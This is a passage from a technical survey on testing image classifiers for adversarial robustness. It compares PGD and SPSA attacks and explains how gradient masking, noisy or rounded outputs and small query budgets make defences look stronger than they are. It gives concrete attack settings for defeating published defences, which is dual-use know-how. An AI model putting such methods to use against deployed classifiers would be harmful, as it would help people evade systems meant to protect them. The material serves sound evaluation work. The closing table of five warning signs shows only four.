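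Their successful attack chose each step by combining results from 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image. The shifts had a standard deviation of 8/255 per pixel, about three times SPSA's usual δ of 0.01. After 100 steps, the normally trained network's accuracy was 0%, compared with the 13.1% Xiao and colleagues had reported. The adversarially trained network's accuracy fell from about 50% to 0.16%. The attack used at least 2 million evaluations per image, more than twice as many as a full SPSA run.

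Tramèr and colleagues describe the attack as using finite differences, like SPSA, but the formula they print averages computed gradients. The difference matters when the loss has jumps. On the staircase-shaped loss from the section on SPSA, the average of computed gradients would still be zero, but comparing losses would show which way the staircase rises.

The adversarially trained network seems to be much less robust with *k*-WTA than it would have been with ordinary activations. In tests by Xiao and colleagues, the same design with ReLU and adversarial training kept 43.6% accuracy under the strongest attack. The attack that reduced the *k*-WTA version to 0.16% was stronger, but adversarially trained networks with ordinary activations have stayed much more accurate than that under later attacks.

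### When PGD attacks the wrong function

A defence with usable gradients can also survive PGD if the attack leaves out part of the defence. Liao and colleagues tested their image cleaner, described in the first section, this way. They called the test white-box, although they had attacked the classifier without the cleaner. The cleaner was an ordinary differentiable network, so Uesato and colleagues needed neither SPSA nor a repaired gradient to cut the defence's accuracy from 75% to 0%.

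They found a similar problem with a detector based on PixelCNN, a generative model. The detector rejected images that the model considered improbable. With a threshold that wrongly rejected 1% of normal CIFAR-10 images, it caught 99.7% of adversarial examples from ordinary PGD at ε = 8. But PGD had been trying only to fool the classifier, and nothing in its loss rewarded probable images. Uesato and colleagues added a term for this:

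$$\text{margin}(x)+\lambda\,\big(-\log p(x)\big)$$

Here *p*(*x*) is the probability that the model assigns to the image, and λ sets how much weight the attack puts on avoiding detection. When PGD was changed to lower this sum, it produced images that fooled the classifier and had a higher *p*(*x*) than the originals, and the detector caught none of them.

PGD may therefore have failed only because the tester ran it on the wrong function. Running SPSA on the classifier alone would have been the same mistake, since it would also have left out the cleaner or the detector.

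### The ICLR 2018 case study

Athalye and colleagues examined all nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose papers claimed robustness against white-box attacks without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partly, within the limits that the original papers had set for the attacker.

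| Defence | Cause of masking | Dataset | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | No usable derivative | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| JPEG and other transformations | No usable derivative | ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | No usable derivative | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Randomness | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Randomness | ImageNet | 0% |
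| PixelDefend | Vanishing gradient | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing gradient | MNIST | 55% |
| Adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

The accuracies are not comparable across defences because the datasets and perturbation budgets differ. The figures for thermometer encoding, the image transformations and PixelDefend show accuracy without adversarial training.

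One of the seven, local intrinsic dimensionality, may not belong in the group. It measures how an input relates to its neighbours, and the researchers who proposed it for detecting adversarial examples told Athalye and colleagues that they had not intended it as a defence. It failed even against an attacker who didn't know it was in use, because it could not detect adversarial examples that the classifier got wrong with high confidence.

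Defense-GAN, the one partial success, searches for a similar image that a generative model can produce, and classifies that image instead of the original. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the images the model could generate. A perfect search would return these images unchanged, so the network would misclassify them. In practice the search is imperfect and often changed them enough to make the attack fail. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded 45% of the time. The remaining 55% accuracy depends on flaws in the search, and a better attack might well remove it.

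Nine papers from one conference are a small sample, and researchers have since changed how they test defences. But all nine had passed peer review, and each presented a defence that was claimed to withstand attackers with full access. Uesato and colleagues independently reached the same conclusion about several of these defences, so a mistake in one team's attack code is an unlikely explanation.

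### Gradient masking without a defence

Ordinary training can mask gradients too. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained networks to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a US ballot. They were studying whether a compromised printing company could add faint patterns to empty bubbles so that a vote-counting machine would read them as marked. None of the networks had a defence against such an attack.

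Each network was attacked with APGD on 500 marked and 500 empty bubbles. The table gives the accuracy under attack of ResNet-20, a small convolutional network, after training on each of two datasets. One contained only clearly filled and clearly empty bubbles, and the other also included artificial marks that were hard to classify.

| ε on the 0-to-255 scale | Clear bubbles, cross-entropy | Clear bubbles, margin loss | With hard marks, cross-entropy | With hard marks, margin loss |
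|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 16.8% | 0% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 30.4% | 0% |
| 16 | 100% | 99.5% | 64.7% | 0% |
| 32 | 100% | 92.1% | 64.7% | 0% |
| 64 | 100% | 50.0% | 64.5% | 0% |
| 255 | 100% | 0% | 64.4% | 0% |

At ε = 255 the attacker can turn an empty bubble into a filled one, yet APGD with cross-entropy left one network with 100% accuracy and the other with 64.4%. Older iterative attacks with cross-entropy, including PGD, also failed to reduce ResNet-20's accuracy to 0% with this unlimited budget. On the network trained with hard marks, accuracy rose as the budget grew from 4 to 16, although true worst-case accuracy cannot rise with the budget.

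The cause was the rounding of very small probabilities, described in the section on PGD. On one training image, ResNet-20 gave the two classes logits of about 49 and −49. The second class should have had a probability of about 3 × 10<sup>−43</sup>, but the computer rounded it to zero, which made the gradient zero too. A similar image with logits of about 19 and −18 still had a usable gradient. Mahmood and colleagues solved the problem by using the difference between the two logits, known as the margin loss, as the loss function. They had meant to use the DLR loss, but its denominator needs a third class, so they kept only the numerator.

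Masking and some real robustness can occur together, as they did in the clear-bubble network. The margin-loss attack made this network fail at large budgets but still left it with 92.1% accuracy at ε = 32, whereas the network trained with hard marks had no robustness even at ε = 4. A tester who knew only that the cross-entropy attack had failed could not have told which network was weaker.

Mahmood and colleagues know of no earlier report of gradient masking in undefended networks. They found it in all three of their convolutional designs, though not in every trained version. On the two transformers and the linear classifier, cross-entropy and the margin loss gave nearly the same results at most budgets. The problem arises from standard number formats and high confidence, so it could easily occur in other tasks with two classes that are simple to tell apart.

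### Masking in recent defences

Cleaning images before classification is still a common defence, now often done with diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, cites work by Kassis and colleagues showing that implementations of this defence computed incorrect gradients through the diffusion steps. Testers who relied on those gradients could overestimate robustness, as PixelDefend's designers had. Kassis and colleagues released a tool, DiffBreak, that computes the gradients correctly. *Auto-ART* still lists gradient masking as an unsolved testing problem, because no single procedure covers deterministic networks, random networks, systems that handle several kinds of input, and systems that act as agents.

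Many authors now check their own defences for masking. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) tests its defence at a range of attack strengths and finds that its advantage over a baseline stays about the same. It takes this as evidence against masking, but the inference is weak for the same reason as the similar one in *MemLoss*. The paper also reports higher accuracy than the baselines under AutoAttack, which is a better test because it includes Square Attack.

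*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) acknowledges that its network obfuscates gradients. The network makes partly discrete choices on the forward pass and uses a smooth approximation on the backward pass, much as BPDA does, but the approximation is poor. The paper therefore tests the network both with gradients from the smooth version and with Square Attack, and reports the lowest accuracy it finds. It also describes networks that are inherently hard to attack with standard methods as a promising direction for defence. Athalye and colleagues had rejected this idea in 2018, arguing that a defence is no more robust just because an attack takes ten seconds instead of one.

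## How a network can defeat SPSA without being robust

SPSA finds its direction by comparing output scores, so it fails when changes in those scores no longer track changes in the true margin. The network may still have as many adversarial examples as it had before the defence was added, and an attacker with the weights may find them easily. Carlini and colleagues warned in 2019 that some defences defeat gradient-free attacks in this way, most commonly by making the network random.

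### Noise in the scores

Suppose the loss that an attacker computes from the scores contains random noise with standard deviation σ, drawn afresh for each query. SPSA subtracts two noisy losses, which gives noise of σ√2, and then divides by 2δ. For each pixel value, one pair therefore adds an error with standard deviation

$$\frac{\sigma\sqrt{2}}{2\delta}=\frac{\sigma}{\delta\sqrt{2}}$$

With σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the error in an estimate from a single pair is about 7. The two-pixel image used earlier has a gradient of (2, −0.1), so one pair is almost useless for estimating either pixel's gradient. Averaging 8,192 pairs reduces the error to about 0.08, which is small enough to make the first pixel's gradient clear and to get the sign of the second right about 90% of the time.

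Real images are harder for SPSA because their gradients consist of many small entries. Suppose each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image has a gradient of size 0.01. Without output noise, the other values cause an error of about 0.55 in SPSA's estimate of each gradient entry. If output noise adds an error of 7, the variance becomes about 164 times as large, so SPSA needs about 164 times as many pairs for an equally good estimate. The noise hardly affects PGD with the margin loss, because adding a random number to a score doesn't change the score's gradient.

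An attacker can reduce the error by increasing δ, though this increases the bias from curvature. Repeating each query and averaging the results also helps, but using new random vectors reduces the error more for the same number of queries, because it also reduces the error from the other pixels.

In *Output Randomization*, Park, Khan and colleagues (2021) added noise to the probabilities that an ImageNet network returned. On 100 images, the NES attack of Ilyas and colleagues always succeeded without noise, but succeeded on 73% with σ = 0.01 and 2% with σ = 0.1. ZOO's success rate fell from 69% without noise to 3% with σ = 0.01. ZOO shifted pixels by 0.0001, so by the formula above this noise adds an error of about 71 to each slope estimate.

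Park and colleagues also let attackers average repeated queries, but only doubled the query limit. Using all the extra queries for averaging would reduce the noise by just 29%. A white-box attacker overcame the defence by averaging a small number of samples, so the adversarial examples still existed. *Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation* (2021) estimates that noise could raise the number of queries needed to 10<sup>15</sup> or more, but even if that estimate is right, it applies only to attackers who depend on queries.

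### Tests of randomised networks

In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) ran SPSA on a randomised defence called random self-ensemble (RSE), which adds noise inside the network and averages several predictions. The table compares RSE with two other CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255. BIM is a white-box attack almost identical to PGD, and Dong and colleagues averaged its gradients for randomised networks. SPSA and 𝒩ATTACK, another score-based attack, could each use up to 20,000 queries per image.

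| Network | Clean images | SPSA | 𝒩ATTACK | BIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 92.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarially trained | 87.3% | 61.1% | 48.6% | 48.3% |
| RSE | 86.1% | 78.7% | 48.6% | 23.5% |

A tester who ran only SPSA would conclude that RSE was much more robust than adversarial training, even though BIM broke far more of RSE's images. Lack of access explains only part of SPSA's failure, because 𝒩ATTACK also used only scores and left accuracy 30 points lower than SPSA did. 𝒩ATTACK learns a distribution of changes that are likely to fool the network, rather than estimating a gradient.

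Dong and colleagues also found that SPSA needed a median change of about 53 of the 255 brightness levels against RSE, while BIM needed fewer than 5.

Croce and Hein found similar gaps in 2020 with Square Attack, which also uses only scores. An ensemble defence had 82.39% accuracy on clean images, 78.61% under Square Attack and 48.81% under APGD with cross-entropy. JEM-0, a classifier that also models how probable an image is, had 73.12% accuracy under Square Attack and 7.19% under APGD.

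Randomness is probably not the main reason for JEM-0's result. Croce and Hein found that its random component had little influence, and they attacked it as if it were deterministic. A fully deterministic network by Chan and colleagues had a similar gap, with 71.43% accuracy under Square Attack and 2.06% under APGD. Randomness is a more plausible cause of the ensemble's result, but the search was also short. Croce and Hein averaged 20 evaluations before accepting each change and cut the attack to 1,000 iterations to save time.

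### Noise in the input

A defender can also add noise to each image before the network classifies it. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) found that how well this works depends on how large the noise is compared with the attacker's shifts. When both were 0.01, the NES attack almost never failed on CIFAR-10. With larger noise or smaller shifts, it failed more often.

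Qin and colleagues then tested whether averaging repeated queries could defeat the defence. With noise of 0.02 and attacker shifts of 0.001, NES failed on 48.4% of CIFAR-10 images. Repeating each query ten times, with ten times as many queries allowed in total, lowered the failure rate only to 34.2%. They concluded that averaging had a limited effect, but the attacker's shifts were only a twentieth the size of the noise. When they tuned both the shifts and the number of repeats against another CIFAR-10 network, NES failed on only 5% of images, compared with 1% without the defence. The defence worked better on ImageNet, where even the tuned attack failed on 24.5%.

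Their theory gives an upper limit on the attacker's remaining error, and this limit rises with the noise. Fu and colleagues object that a defence needs a lower limit, because raising the upper limit allows the attacker to do worse but doesn't prove that the attacker will.

### Outputs that hide information

The example network in the previous section rounds its scores to four decimal places, which leaves PGD with a gradient of zero. SPSA can estimate a nonzero gradient for this network only if its two shifted images produce different rounded scores.

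Suppose a two-class network has a margin of 2, so the correct class has a probability of 88.08%, and the margin's gradient has size 0.01 for each of 3,072 pixel values. With δ = 0.01, the probabilities for the two images in an SPSA pair typically differ by about 0.001. SPSA can easily detect this difference if the network returns probabilities to four decimals. If it returns only two decimals, both images almost always get 0.88 and the gradient estimate is zero. Increasing δ to 0.1 solves the problem, because the two images then get different values in nearly half the pairs.

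Rounding hinders SPSA more when the network is highly confident. Once the margin exceeds about 10, the probability is above 99.995% and rounds to 1.0000 even at four decimals. If the margin stays that high at every shifted image, using more pairs cannot help. A tester with the weights can avoid this by running SPSA on the unrounded logits, but an outsider has to use whatever the service returns.

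Computer arithmetic can flatten scores in the same way. A defence called random logit scaling multiplies all the logits by a random number between 0.5 and 10. In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) suggest that this sometimes gives the top class a probability of practically 1 and every other class 0. The attacker then gets almost no gradient from the scores, although the predicted class doesn't change.

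Some services return only the top class and its score. An attacker who wants any wrong answer can still use SPSA to lower that score. Forcing a particular wrong answer is harder, because the attacker can't see the desired class's score until that class appears in the results. NES can avoid this problem by starting from an image of that class, as in the skiing example.

### What label-only attacks can still do

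If a service returns only labels, SPSA measures no difference between its two shifted images unless they receive different labels. An attacker can still get a continuous measure from the position of the decision boundary, the border between images that the network gets right and wrong. Starting from the original image, the attacker picks a direction and finds a point along it where the label is wrong. The attacker then tests the midpoint and repeatedly halves the interval to locate a crossing point. Twenty halvings narrow it down to about a millionth of the original interval. Dong and colleagues include an attack that treats the problem as continuous in this way and estimates a gradient to solve it.

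Carlini and colleagues note that a defence is less likely to block label-only attacks by accident than score-based ones. Rounding or flattening the scores doesn't affect a label-only attack as long as the predicted class stays the same. The Boundary Attack, which is label-only, often finds changes nearly as small as those found by the best white-box attacks.

Randomness can also disrupt label-only attacks. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (Byun, Go and Kim, 2021) points out that these attacks work close to the boundary, where even slight noise can change the label. Dong and colleagues found that RSE resisted both label-only attacks and SPSA. A tester who suspects that randomness has defeated SPSA can therefore get the same misleading result from a label-only attack.

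### Dashed Line Defense

Fu and colleagues designed Dashed Line Defense to mislead attackers who use scores. It leaves the network and its predicted label unchanged, and adjusts only the top score so that the margin looks different. The defence divides the range of possible margins into intervals of length 6, and each interval into narrow stripes. In half the stripes, the displayed margin rises with the true one. In the others, it falls as the true one rises. With Fu and colleagues' settings, a margin *L* between 0 and 6 appears as either 1.8 + 0.7*L* or 1.8 − 0.3*L*:

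| True margin | Displayed margin |
|---|---|
| 5.0 | 0.30 |
| 3.9 | 4.53 |
| 3.8 | 0.66 |
| 3.7 | 4.39 |
| 3.5 | 0.75 |

Suppose an attack lowers the true margin from 3.9 to 3.8. The displayed margin drops sharply, so the attack accepts the change. After that, any further reduction in the true margin looks like a setback unless it takes the true margin below zero and fools the network, while a move back up to 5.0 looks like progress.

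An earlier defence by Chen and colleagues (2022) reversed the slope throughout each interval. Fu and colleagues defeated it with an attack that switches to maximising the displayed margin when it gets stuck, which cut a WideResNet's accuracy from 73.4% to 22.2%. The stripes in Fu and colleagues' own defence make both minimising and maximising the displayed margin unreliable.

They tested it on 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet images with ε = 0.05, using Square Attack with 2,500 queries. These are the WideResNet results:

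| Version of Square Attack | No defence | Dashed Line Defense |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.6% | 72.3% |
| Switches direction when stuck | 5.9% | 71.9% |
| Accepts half of all worse changes | 36.4% | 64.8% |
| Accepts worse changes less often over time | 58.1% | 60.9% |

Fu and colleagues treat 60.9% as the defence's result against the worst adaptive attack. But the same attack left an undefended network with 58.1% accuracy, so it is a poor attack on any network. The test provides little evidence about how the defence would perform against a well-designed adaptive attack.

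They also prove that, under certain assumptions, a standard attack has an exponentially small chance of success even with unlimited queries. The assumptions include an initial margin of at least 6 and changes too small to jump between intervals. The attack still broke 27.7% of the images, presumably because many of them did not meet these conditions.

The proof covers a version that chooses between the two formulas at random. Fu and colleagues advise against using this version because an attacker can repeat a query until both answers appear. The attacker can then follow the larger answer, which always rises with the true margin. They say getting both answers takes five queries on average when the two are equally likely, but the correct figure is three, because the first query gives one answer and the other takes two more queries on average.

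Fu and colleagues did not test SPSA, but it might do better than these versions of Square Attack if its shifts were large enough to cross many stripes, because the average of the two formulas, 1.8 + 0.2*L*, still rises with the true margin. But the difference between the formulas would act like a lot of noise.

The paper does not claim white-box robustness, and it says that the defence neither helps nor hinders label-only attacks. The defence doesn't move the decision boundary, so every adversarial example for the original network still works.

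### Gradient Confusion

Javeri and colleagues use the network's own gradients to mislead the attacker. For each query, their defence computes how the logits depend on the pixels, then searches for output probabilities that would give an attacker a gradient pointing as far as possible from the true one. It must keep the top class the same and change the probabilities by at most 0.5 in total. The defence adds about 15% to the time for each prediction. It is deterministic, so averaging repeated queries doesn't remove the changes.

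On a CIFAR-10 network at ε = 0.05, the defence cut Square Attack's success rate with 1,000 queries from 99.38% to 30.71%. The success rate of Bandits, which estimates gradients, fell from 98.03% to 28.12%. Square Attack's successful runs averaged 11 queries, compared with 112 without the defence. The attack seems to have fooled the network on the easiest images almost at once and then rarely succeeded on the rest.

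Over 100 steps of Square Attack on ten CIFAR-10 images, the misleading gradient was on average only about 25 to 28 degrees away from the true one. A short step 28 degrees off still achieves 88% of the best possible change. At that angle, a random search with small steps would make a wrong decision about 16% of the time. The angles were larger on ImageNet, often around 50 degrees, but the misleading direction would still usually help the attacker.

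The adaptive tests on ImageNet were too weak to show that the defence withstands adaptive attacks, because the adaptive attacks succeeded less often than the ordinary one. Plain Square Attack succeeded on 33.83% of images with a vision transformer. Averaging ten answers per query reduced this to 24.04%, which is unsurprising because a deterministic defence gives the same answer all ten times. A version that alternates between lowering and raising the loss succeeded on 30.12%.

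Javeri and colleagues ran neither SPSA nor a white-box attack, and they limit their claims to attackers who use scores. The defence doesn't change the top class, so a label-only attacker gets the same labels as from the undefended network.

### Detecting a sequence of queries

A service that checks past queries for signs of an attack can easily detect SPSA, because each step sends thousands of nearly identical images. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Chen, Carlini and Wagner tested whether NES could avoid detection by transforming every image before sending it. With each transformation they tried, an attack still triggered at least 100 detections on average.

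An attacker could instead leave long gaps between related queries. Qin and colleagues note that the service would then need to store and search a long history of queries, which could be very expensive. Researchers were still developing new detectors in 2025, including one that examines how an attacker's images change from query to query.

Detection doesn't affect an attacker who has the weights and finds an adversarial example offline, because the attacker needs to send only the finished image. A tester who leaves the detector on during an SPSA run measures the detector and the network together.

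### Too few queries

SPSA can also fail on a network that doesn't hide its scores. In Dong and colleagues' benchmark, the adversarially trained network kept 61.1% accuracy under SPSA with 20,000 queries. 𝒩ATTACK reduced this to 48.6% with the same number of queries, so SPSA had missed many adversarial examples that an attacker could find from scores alone. A full SPSA run with Uesato and colleagues' settings allows about 41 times as many evaluations as the benchmark did.

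A small query budget is even less useful on larger images. On a 224 by 224 colour photograph, 1,000 queries allow a single step with 500 pairs, and the resulting gradient estimate has a cosine similarity of only about 0.06 with the true gradient. Spreading the queries over more steps makes each estimate less accurate.

*Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (2020) ran SPSA with many more queries on CIFAR-10, using 100 steps and batch sizes from 256 to 2,048. Its networks were more accurate under SPSA than under white-box attacks, and the paper concludes that they did not mask their gradients. If the batch size counts pairs, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients is about 0.28 for the smallest batch and 0.63 for the largest. The attack with 256 pairs could have failed because its estimates were poor, so the result with 2,048 is better evidence for the paper's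 conclusion. But the paper used a δ of 0.001, a tenth of the usual value, which makes SPSA less effective when the loss has small steps.

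## How to read the two results together

An attacker who has a network's weights can also compute its output scores, so PGD, which uses the weights, should do at least as well as SPSA, which uses only the scores. If SPSA succeeds on many images where PGD fails, the gradients that PGD follows are probably misleading. Athalye and colleagues list this result among the signs of gradient masking.

The rule strictly holds only for the best possible attack with each kind of access. A single PGD run can do worse than a single SPSA run because of an unlucky starting point, a poor step size or an unsuitable loss, so it is normal for a few images to be broken only by SPSA. The rule also doesn't work in reverse. A network may have masked gradients even if SPSA does worse on it than PGD, because randomness, rounding and too few queries can all make SPSA fail.

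### Comparing the attacks image by image

Comparing only the two robust accuracies can hide masking that affects some of the images. Suppose PGD breaks 530 of 1,000 images and SPSA breaks 490, so the robust accuracies are 47% and 51%. PGD looks like the stronger attack, and it probably is if SPSA's 490 images are all among PGD's 530. In that case, the two attacks together leave 47% accuracy. But the same two accuracies are possible with as few as 20 images in common. SPSA would then have broken 470 images that PGD missed, and the two attacks together would leave 0%.

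A tester therefore needs to record which attacks succeeded on each image. The table gives invented counts for two networks.

| Images out of 1,000 | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| PGD breaks | 530 | 250 |
| SPSA breaks | 490 | 900 |
| Both break | 488 | 240 |
| Only PGD breaks | 42 | 10 |
| Only SPSA breaks | 2 | 660 |
| At least one breaks | 532 | 910 |
| Accuracy under both attacks together | 46.8% | 9.0% |

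PGD found adversarial examples for 530 images on network A, and SPSA broke 488 of those images (92%), so SPSA was clearly working. SPSA also broke two images that PGD missed. It would have broken far more if PGD had missed a large group of images that were about equally easy to attack. PGD could easily have missed the two by chance, since extra PGD starts alone broke a larger share of images on the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues. The tester should rerun PGD on the two images with more starts, and report 46.8% as the upper limit on robust accuracy.

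The counts also show that PGD's lead on network A is more than sampling noise. On 44 images, one attack succeeded and the other failed, and PGD was the one that succeeded on 42 of them. The two accuracies alone show only a four-point gap, which is less than two standard errors if the accuracies come from separate samples of 1,000 images.

On network B, PGD alone would suggest 75% robust accuracy, but SPSA found adversarial examples for 660 images on which PGD had failed, too many to be due to chance. The tester should next run PGD on those 660 images with a different loss, larger steps and more starts. If that works, the original settings were the problem. If it doesn't, the tester should look for a part of the network that blocks the gradient and work around it with BPDA or gradient averaging. The combined figure of 9% may also be too high, because it depends almost entirely on SPSA, and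 PGD with a repaired gradient might succeed on many of the 90 remaining images.

The comparison is fair only if both attacks use the same images, the same ε and the same loss. If PGD uses cross-entropy and SPSA uses the margin, SPSA may do better only because of its better loss. Uesato and colleagues used the margin for both. Using cross-entropy for both can make both attacks fail. On the ballot images that Mahmood and colleagues studied, one network's predictions were so confident that its cross-entropy loss rounded to zero. Small shifts in the image would leave the loss at zero, so SPSA would measure no difference, PGD would get no gradient, and the network would wrongly appear robust.

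It also helps to leave out images that the network gets wrong before any attack, because they count as successes for both attacks. If network A has 87% accuracy on clean images, 130 of the 488 shared successes were already wrong. Excluding these, SPSA broke 358 of the 400 images that PGD broke, or about 90%.

Counting successes ignores how close a failed attack came. Suppose PGD brings an image's margin down to 3 and SPSA brings it down to 0.2. Both attacks fail, but SPSA found a point in the ball where the network is much closer to an error, and PGD missed it. Uesato and colleagues therefore also plotted each image's final margin under PGD against its final margin under SPSA. A point far from the diagonal represents an image on which one attack did much better than the other, even if neither fooled the network.

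### Adversarially trained networks

Network A's counts match a real result. Uesato and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on PGD examples, following Mądry and colleagues, and attacked it at ε = 8. The network kept 47% accuracy under PGD and 51% under SPSA. Only 0.2% of images, or two in a test of 1,000, were misclassified under SPSA but not under PGD.

Uesato and colleagues had not expected to find masking, since adversarial training adds nothing that blocks the gradient. But a network can also learn to mask its gradients, as earlier work had shown in networks trained against a one-step attack. Uesato and colleagues wanted to know whether a subtler version occurred with stronger attacks. On almost all images, PGD and SPSA reached similar margins.

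They called the result "far from conclusive", but it fitted other evidence that PGD was close to the best possible attack on ordinary differentiable networks. Mądry and colleagues had found that runs from many different starting points ended at similar losses, and a 2017 study had found PGD nearly optimal on small networks. Because the test used only 1,000 images, the true share of images that SPSA alone could break might be as high as about 0.7%, which is still very small. But Croce and Hein's improved version of PGD later found slightly more adversarial examples on Mądry and colleagues' network.

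A later test shows that both attacks can miss the same adversarial examples. In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) added unlabelled images to adversarial training, which made a CIFAR-10 network more robust. At ε = 8/255, the network kept 61.1% accuracy under PGD with 200 steps and 20 starts, and 64.9% under SPSA with up to 40 steps and a batch size of 8,192. The two attacks usually reached similar margins, and SPSA rarely did better. Uesato and colleagues took this as further evidence that the network was not masking its gradients.

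But a third attack, MultiTargeted, cut accuracy to 56.3%. It runs PGD separately towards each wrong class *t*, lowering

$$z_y - z_t$$

where $z_y$ is the logit of the correct class. Ordinary PGD uses the margin, which compares the correct class with whichever other class currently has the highest score. It can therefore spend all its steps on a class that starts out close but that it can't reach within the ball. Running ordinary PGD for longer did not solve this. Uesato and colleagues found that 1,000 starts of 100 steps were slightly less effective than 20 starts of 200.

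PGD and SPSA had thus agreed on a figure that was at least 4.8 points too high. This isn't very surprising, because both searched for a lower margin by moving gradually from one image to the next, so both could get stuck in the same places. Among the images that only MultiTargeted had broken, Uesato and colleagues found two on which PGD's final loss varied between starts, and they took this as evidence of masking. They also plotted the loss around four images from this group. It was smooth, but from a large part of the ball it still led PGD away from the adversarial example.

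### When SPSA is simply weak

In most tests SPSA does worse than PGD, and researchers often conclude from this that the gradients are sound. The stronger the SPSA attack, the better the result supports that conclusion.

Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, tested classifiers that score an input by comparing it with the training examples. They report that these kernel machines are more robust than normally trained neural networks, and sometimes more robust than adversarially trained ones. On KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, one kernel machine kept 73.4% accuracy under PGD at ε = 40/255, compared with 28.0% for an adversarially trained convolutional network. Masked gradients could produce such a high figure, so the check against SPSA matters a great deal.

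Their SPSA attack averaged 16 random vectors per step, or 32 for the type of kernel machine that kept 73.4%. For a 784-pixel image, the formula in the section on SPSA gives a cosine of about 0.14 with 16 vectors and 0.20 with 32. It would give about 0.96 with the 8,192 pairs in the 2018 paper's algorithm.

Many steps can make up for some of this noise. Suppose that every pixel's gradient has the same size and stays constant, and that each step moves every pixel by ε/10 in the direction given by the estimate's sign. With 16 vectors, about 56% of the signs are correct. The average pixel then moves about a tenth of the way to the correct edge of its range after ten steps, and about half of the way after 100. Yadav and colleagues ran PGD for 100 steps of ε/10. If they ran SPSA for as long, it was a usable attack but much weaker than PGD.

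Their results fit this estimate. One of the kernel machines, a support vector machine (a standard kind of classifier), had 90.5% accuracy on clean KMNIST images. SPSA reduced its accuracy to 76.3% at ε = 32/255, while PGD reduced it to 76.8% at only 12/255. SPSA therefore needed more than twice the budget to do about the same damage.

At 40/255, PGD left 11.4% accuracy and SPSA left 69.2%. PGD caused new errors on 79% of the test set and SPSA on 21%. SPSA therefore missed at least 73% of the images that PGD broke, compared with only about 10% on network A. An attack that misses most of the known adversarial examples would probably also miss any that masked gradients hid from PGD. Yadav and colleagues nevertheless took SPSA's weaker result as confirmation that this classifier's gradients were not masked.

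They may well be right, but PGD's results are better evidence. At 55/255, PGD reduced accuracy to less than 1%, so the gradients led to adversarial examples for nearly every image. PGD's results are less reassuring at small budgets. At 8/255, accuracy under PGD was still 82.9%, and some images might have adversarial examples that neither attack found.

For one family of models, the same SPSA attack did reveal masking. A random feature classifier approximates a kernel machine by passing the image through a large set of random functions, which is faster when there are many training examples. These are the results for one based on the Laplacian kernel, with 50,000 random features, on KMNIST:

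| ε | PGD | SPSA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.4% | 89.4% |
| 1/255 | 87.2% | 77.1% |
| 8/255 | 84.6% | 30.1% |
| 20/255 | 81.1% | 8.6% |
| 55/255 | 59.4% | 8.0% |

The totals alone show that at 8/255, at least 54.5% of the images were broken by SPSA but not by PGD, because SPSA's total is higher by that much. Every adversarial example SPSA found is real, even though using only 16 vectors per step makes it a weak attack whose failures prove little.

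Yadav and colleagues attribute the masking to the heavy-tailed distribution from which this classifier draws its random frequencies, though they say they have not fully explained it. Some of the frequencies are extremely high and put fine ripples on the loss, so a computed gradient mostly measures the slope of the ripples (see the section on SPSA). Classifiers based on the Gaussian kernel also draw some high frequencies, but PGD can recover from bad gradients over several steps. One such classifier kept 42.9% accuracy under PGD and 49.2% under SPSA at 8/255 on Fashion-MNIST. The small gap makes this a much better check than the one on the support vector machine.

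A tally of winning attacks is even harder to interpret. *When Normalization Selects the Sign* (Friedewald, Alla and colleagues, 2026) studied a small classifier that looks for tampering in simulated power-grid data and runs on a simulated quantum computer. They ran PGD and SPSA for ten steps on each input and kept whichever result had the higher loss. PGD won 3,198 of 3,200 comparisons and SPSA won 2.

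These numbers don't show how many inputs SPSA fooled. It could have fooled every input that PGD did and still lost each comparison by a tiny amount. SPSA's steps also seem to have been too small. Its step size started at 0.02 and shrank with each step. If that was the distance each coordinate moved, the ten steps add up to about 0.089, and because the attack started at zero, it could not have reached the edge of the allowed region at the two largest of the four budgets, 0.1125 and 0.15. PGD's steps added up to 2.5 times the budget. Noise was a smaller problem for SPSA because the attacker controlled only ten numbers. In ten dimensions, a gradient estimate from even a single random vector has a cosine of about 0.32 with the true gradient.

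A tester can check SPSA's strength by running it with the same settings on an undefended network. If it fails there, its failure on the defended network is not evidence of robustness. If it succeeds, it may still be too weak to test the defended network. In the benchmark by Dong and colleagues, SPSA defeated an undefended network completely but missed many adversarial examples on an adversarially trained one. A better guide is the share of PGD's successes on the defended network that SPSA repeats, which the tester can calculate from the image-by-image counts.

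### Five warning signs

When SPSA beats PGD, the result matches one of the five signs of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues described in 2018. A properly working gradient attack should not produce any of these signs.

| Warning sign | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack does better than an iterative one | An iterative attack can correct its direction as it goes |
| An attack without gradients does better than one with them | The attacker with gradients has more information |
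| An attack with no limit on the change fails on some images | The attacker can replace the whole image |
| Random sampling finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses | A guided search should beat guessing, even with 100,000 or more guesses |
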